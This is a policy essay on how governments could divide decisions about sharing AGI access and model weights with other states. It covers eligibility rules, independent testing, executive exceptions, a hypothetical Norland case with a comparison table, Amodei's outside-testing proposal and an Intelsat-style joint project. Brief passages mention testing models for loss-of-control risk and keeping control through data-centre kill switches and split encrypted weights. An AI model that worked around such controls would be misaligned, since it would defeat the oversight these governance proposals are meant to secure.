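Dutch judges checked only whether the minister had applied the right test in an export decision and left the rest to the government. A legislature could divide a decision to share AGI much more finely. Someone has to write the eligibility rule, find the facts, judge relations with the recipient, agree the terms, grant any exceptions and, if things go badly, cut off access. These jobs need different skills, and only some need to be done by someone voters can remove.

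### Six steps and who could take them

An eligibility rule might let any democracy use an AGI remotely, and let treaty allies hold the model weights if they accept inspections. Choosing which states qualify is a political decision, and a legislature is well placed to make it because it can debate the rule before any state applies.

But the rule also needs a technical definition of the models it covers, and such definitions go out of date. The AI Diffusion Rule set its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, and the EU's AI Act has one at 10²⁵. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. A threshold can also miss dangerous models, because fine-tuning and other training that uses little compute can change what a model can do, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US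 Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*. Legislators could choose which states to share with and let a technical agency keep the definition current.

An independent body could gather the evidence for a sharing decision. It could test what a model can do by trying to make it write working attack code, and whether a recipient's site is secure by trying to steal a dummy file from it. In the United States, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, does much of the testing. By May 2026 the government had testing agreements with five developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported doubts about whether CAISI could still share its findings with the public. If it can't, voters and allies will be unable to tell whether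 its tests improve the government's decisions.

The elected executive should judge relations with the recipient state. Diplomats and spies can supply only some of the evidence for predicting whether an ally will still be friendly in five years. The executive also deals with that state on all other matters.

The terms of a sharing agreement are partly political and partly technical. A president can decide whether to give another state remote access to AGI in exchange for a naval base. Engineers are better at deciding how the host should log requests, how many requests the recipient may send per hour, and what would count as suspicious use.

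An exception allows AGI to be shared with a recipient that fails the rule. Granting one is a political choice, and one named elected leader should make it and publish the reasons, because exceptions are an easy way to do favours. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. A president could do the same for a friendly political party abroad.

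Who should cut off access depends on the reason. If somebody is stealing the model, the company hosting it should act first and tell the government afterwards. If the recipient may have broken the terms, investigators should establish whether it did. If the recipient has invaded a neighbour, the executive has to decide whether to keep supplying it. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Those reports could give officials earlier warning of theft.

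The response can be partial. After the June shutdown, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) called for options between those two extremes. A host could, for example, suspend one ministry's account or block requests about hacking while investigators worked.

The White House has been combining most of these steps. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected customers in June 2026, it sent the government a list of them and received feedback, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Company executives said they could not give details of how the approvals worked. A customer left off the list could not know whether officials doubted its security, distrusted its home country or disliked it. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only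 a select group of companies would see the administration's rules for vetting models. An ally that wanted to qualify would have to guess at the rules or ask one of those companies.

### How AGI differs from uranium and aircraft parts

The supplier of a reactor or fighter jet keeps some influence over the buyer, who will need more fuel or new parts. A recipient of model weights may want the next model, but it can keep running the old one for as long as it has working chips, because weights do not wear out. Any check on sharing weights therefore has to come before the transfer.

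Remote access has almost the opposite problem, because it can end suddenly. A hospital could lose a hosted model in the middle of a shift, whereas a power station can run for months on fuel it has already loaded. Just Security reported that after the June 2026 order, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a technologically dependent nation "can be unplugged overnight". The rules on ending remote access may therefore matter more to a state that has it than those on granting it.

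Private companies also own the models. Governments had long experience with the uranium and aircraft parts that private firms exported, but an AI developer knows far more about its newest model than any official does. The developer may also not want to share the model, so a president could promise an ally the weights only for the company to refuse to hand over its most valuable property. A sharing law would have to state whether the government can compel the company to share and what the government would pay.

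Unlike uranium, which stays the same during a licensing dispute, models also change faster than officials can review them. Anthropic went from Mythos to Mythos 5 and then Mythos 5.1 in about five months. A 60-day review of each would have lasted for much of the time it was the company's newest model. An approval could instead cover every version up to a tested level of ability and lapse when a new version exceeded that level.

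### A worked example with three requests

Suppose a company called Halden has built AGI in Norland, an imaginary democracy with an elected president. Norland could handle foreign requests in four ways:

- **Executive licence alone.** The president decides, and nobody else has to see the application.
- **Executive licence with legislative review.** The president decides, and parliament then has 60 days in which a simple majority can block the licence. Unlike an American president facing a vote against an arms sale, Norland's president cannot veto the result.
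- **Independent findings with an override.** Inspectors whom the president cannot dismiss publish findings on the model and the recipient's security. The president chooses the recipients, but can share with one that fails only by publishing a signed override.
- **Agency decision with referral upward.** An independent agency applies the government's guidelines and refers important cases to the president. Nobody can reverse a decision that the agency makes itself.

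Three requests arrive. The safety institute of Westria, an ally, wants remote access to test Halden's next model, which goes on sale in six weeks. Westria's government also wants a copy of the weights for its own data centre, where one engineer could copy them unnoticed. Fixing this weakness would take six months, and Westria hints that it will close a Norlandic radar station if it has to wait. Norland's president wants to offer remote access to hospitals and universities in Karsia, a rival, if Karsia scraps 300 missiles.

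The table gives plausible results. The delays are assumptions, chosen to show how the arrangements differ.

| Request | Arrangement | Likely outcome | Delay | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Executive alone | Either, depending on the president's priorities | Days | President, if the public hears of it |
| Testing | Legislative review | Approved, but too late | 60 days | President and parliament |
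| Testing | Findings and override | Approved | One week | President |
| Testing | Agency and referral | Approved | One week | Agency director |
| Weights | Executive alone | Approved despite the flaw | One month | President |
| Weights | Legislative review | Depends on whether parliament learns of the flaw | Three months | President and parliament |
| Weights | Findings and override | Approved after repairs, or sooner by override | Seven months, or two with an override | President |
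| Weights | Agency and referral | President decides, if the agency refers it | Two months | President, or the director if there is no referral |
| Arms bargain | Executive alone | Agreed | None after talks end | President |
| Arms bargain | Legislative review | Agreed, or blocked | 60 days after talks end | President and parliament |
| Arms bargain | Findings and override | Agreed, with tighter limits on use | None if testing happens during talks | President |
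| Arms bargain | Agency and referral | Agreed after referral | Two weeks after talks end | President |

Legislative review does the most harm when it delays the institute's request to test the model, which is the least dangerous request. The testers would get access only after the model had gone on sale, when a flaw might already have hurt somebody. Parliament could solve this by exempting short periods of testing from review. Inspectors could also speed up such requests by certifying the institute's security once a year instead of each time.

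If the president decides alone, a foreign safety institute may lose access for reasons unrelated to testing. Something like this happened to Britain's institute in September 2026. Chatham House had argued in July that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared AI crisis. An agency would probably decide more consistently. Voters could not remove its director, but that seems acceptable because the stakes are low and the access ends within weeks.

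The weights are a much harder case. A president deciding alone might know about the flaw and still approve the transfer to save the radar station. That could be the right choice, but the public might learn of the risk only after a theft. Parliament could stop the transfer, but its members would probably depend on the president's officials for information about Westria's security.

Independent inspectors would announce that the site had failed, without revealing details that could help thieves. The president could then wait for repairs, or override the finding and explain why the radar station was worth the risk. The inspectors would not decide whether Westria was a good ally, and the president could not claim that they had called the site safe. The law might also make her wait 30 days after an override to give parliament time to act, which is why the table allows two months.

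If an agency refers only important cases to the president, the result depends on who decides which cases are important. Swedish law normally leaves that judgment to the agency. If Norland's law did the same, the director might treat Westria as a routine customer and send the weights without referring the case, and the transfer could not be reversed. Requiring the agency to refer every transfer of weights would prevent this. But the president could then keep the agency's file secret, and the decision would look much like one she had made alone.

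In the bargain with Karsia, only elected leaders can decide whether 300 missiles are worth the access. But inspectors could tell the president whether Halden's monitoring would detect a university researcher asking for help with missile guidance. If not, she could narrow the offer before signing. Legislative review might block the agreement, but a deal approved by parliament would be worth more to Karsia because the next president would find it harder to abandon.

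The agency's role could grow after the signing. Two years later, Karsia might ask to add 40 laboratories to the list of users. If the agency approved this as routine administration, it could greatly expand a rival's access without any elected leader deciding to. The agreement should state how many users and how much computing power it covers, and require the president to approve any increase.

Karsia would also worry about a false accusation. If a Norlandic official claimed that Karsia had kept 20 missiles, Karsian hospitals could lose the model that afternoon. Requiring an independent inspection before any cut-off would make the offer more attractive to Karsia, though Norland would want an exception for theft or attack. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses a similar division for a much wider agreement, based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, states without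 nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return get access to peaceful nuclear technology. In an AI version, inspectors from an international body would establish and report serious violations, but cutting off access to shared computing power would depend on governments acting together.

### Amodei's call for outside testing

Two days before the June 2026 order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a system for the fact-finding step. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to airliners, which a government agency must approve before they carry passengers. He had previously favoured requiring developers to disclose their tests, because it was still unclear what form the dangers would take and badly aimed rules might miss them. He thought the hacking abilities of Mythos had changed that.

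Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would test large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could work for the government or for private organisations that it authorised. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block a model or withdraw one already released. Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

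Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) suggests options for how the protection might work. An agency could be limited to acting on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, rather than on its own opinion of the model. It might have to ask a court for any penalty. In an emergency it could restrict a model at once, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to treat equally capable models alike. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, it could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

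Under Amodei's proposal, outside evaluators would find the facts, and an agency and the courts would decide whether the model could stay on the market. This would have made the June order much harder to issue, because Commerce would have needed either an evaluator's finding or another listed violation, as well as a reason for leaving comparable models alone. Rozenshtein contrasted the proposal with what he called a "standardless export letter".

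*Trump v. Slaughter* would also weaken these safeguards less than it would weaken a board with fixed-term members, because a president who dismissed the head of the agency still could not dismiss the judge or easily rewrite an evaluation that was already public.

However, the proposal covers whether a model may be released, not which foreign states may receive it. A model could pass all four tests and still help a rival's army plan an invasion. Amodei separately proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. Members would also cooperate on cyber defence, drones and intelligence. He does not list model weights among the things to be shared. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the US government would presumably still decide who could use American models. The coalition would gradually admit less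 like-minded countries that met its standards, but Amodei does not explain who would judge whether they had.

Some of Amodei's critics blamed him for the order on Anthropic. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, said Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" had brought it about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, agreed that the company had invited far-reaching controls, but he also objected that the order politicised AI. Anthropic also has an interest in the details, because it would have to follow the rules it was proposing.

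A more practical objection is that evaluators may lack capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined another framework, which would make developers submit models to CAISI before release but let them go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. It concluded that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Anthropic's version avoids this by treating a missing evaluation as a violation, but slow evaluators could then delay a harmless model.

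The institute also questioned building a private testing industry from nothing. It thought that with only about five frontier developers to test, government testers might be faster and more independent. Anthropic accepts that a government agency would ideally be able to do this work. Private evaluators may depend on the industry for money, and American government testers work for a president who may want a particular result.

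### Intelsat and a shared AGI project

Several states could also own an AGI project together and vote on who gets access. Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI, published a proposal for this in 2025. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, bases the project on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

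The United States could have built the network alone. It chose partners because it wanted to win goodwill in developing countries during the Cold War and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly serving mainly rich countries. AT&T was used to negotiating with foreign governments by itself, but the State Department thought the government should oversee talks on something so important.

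Under the agreements of 1964, the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent on top of the American share, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay the Americans on these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

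Members had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, so joining settled much of what would be shared with them. But Intelsat struggled to get information about military satellites, which American arms export rules restricted. Intelsat controlled what it owned, but the US government still decided what else its partners could learn. This seriously limits the comparison with AGI, which would have far more military uses than communications satellites did.

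In January 2026, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* set out a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. The draft reserves 10 per cent for countries in good standing and leaves 23 per cent for later members to buy.

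Votes would be based on equity. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have alone. Releasing a model's weights, deploying a model or ruling on a country's standing would need two-thirds. If votes matched equity shares exactly, the United States could block any of these decisions, but to approve one it would need about 15 more percentage points, roughly the combined share of all the other founders. The proposal's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits this requirement.

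The project would back up the voting rules with technology. If feasible, engineers would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. An American president who wanted to give the weights to a favoured government would need help from five other governments. Unlike the Baruch Plan, which would have removed national vetoes over punishment, this plan would let the government American voters elect block any transfer.

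Non-member countries in good standing would get restricted remote access, a share of the profits and the right to trade in products made with AI. To qualify, a country would have to show that it had not trained a model using more than 10²⁷ operations without permission, and it must not have attacked a member. Inspectors could check whether a country had kept to the training limit, and evidence would help establish who was behind an attack. But under the draft, members would decide a country's standing by the same weighted vote as any other political decision. A country could meet both conditions and still lose access because members disliked its government. Publishing the inspectors' findings before the vote would make that harder to hide.

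A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, for a joint project to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. Forethought lists the problem among its open questions. Splitting the weights would help protect a finished model, but engineers from nine countries would still take their know-how home.

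The 2026 proposal is also a tentative draft. Its author did not plan to continue that line of research and expected many details to be wrong. He worried about bureaucracy and the concentration of power, and admitted that the small membership would be unjust to most of the world's people. Speed could also be a problem. Intelsat's founders took two years to get from an American statute to a signed agreement, which was quick for diplomacy but would be slow for frontier AI.

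### Other proposals for sharing access

Some proposals would leave the choice with one government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* outlines a US-led partnership in which American leaders would presumably have the largest say over which allies qualified.

The G7's "trusted partners" idea depended even more on Washington. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that a limited number of partners would be exempt from the June ban on foreign users. According to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*, the scheme could have covered companies as well as countries, and allied representatives raised it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick around a dinner at the summit. Lutnick had signed the ban, and the allies were asking him to decide who would be exempt.

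A rival would want more say than that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for restricting dangerous AI development, but its structure might suit a bargain like the one between Norland and Karsia. Under the draft, a technical body could make decisions quickly, and an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, could overrule it. Either country could veto any of the body's decisions.

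This would keep elected American leaders in control of what the United States had to accept, but it would also let China veto a decision directed at China, which is the problem Baruch wanted to avoid. The draft allows vetoes partly because powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their interests. If a rival used its veto to protect a violation, the other side could respond only by ending access on its own.

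*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a further step, a single global development project that participating states would oversee together. They could spend more of its resources on safety and keep restrictions on developers outside it. But the project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and might become powerful relative to any single member. If the restrictions could end only once a particular state had joined the project, that state could keep them in force by staying out.
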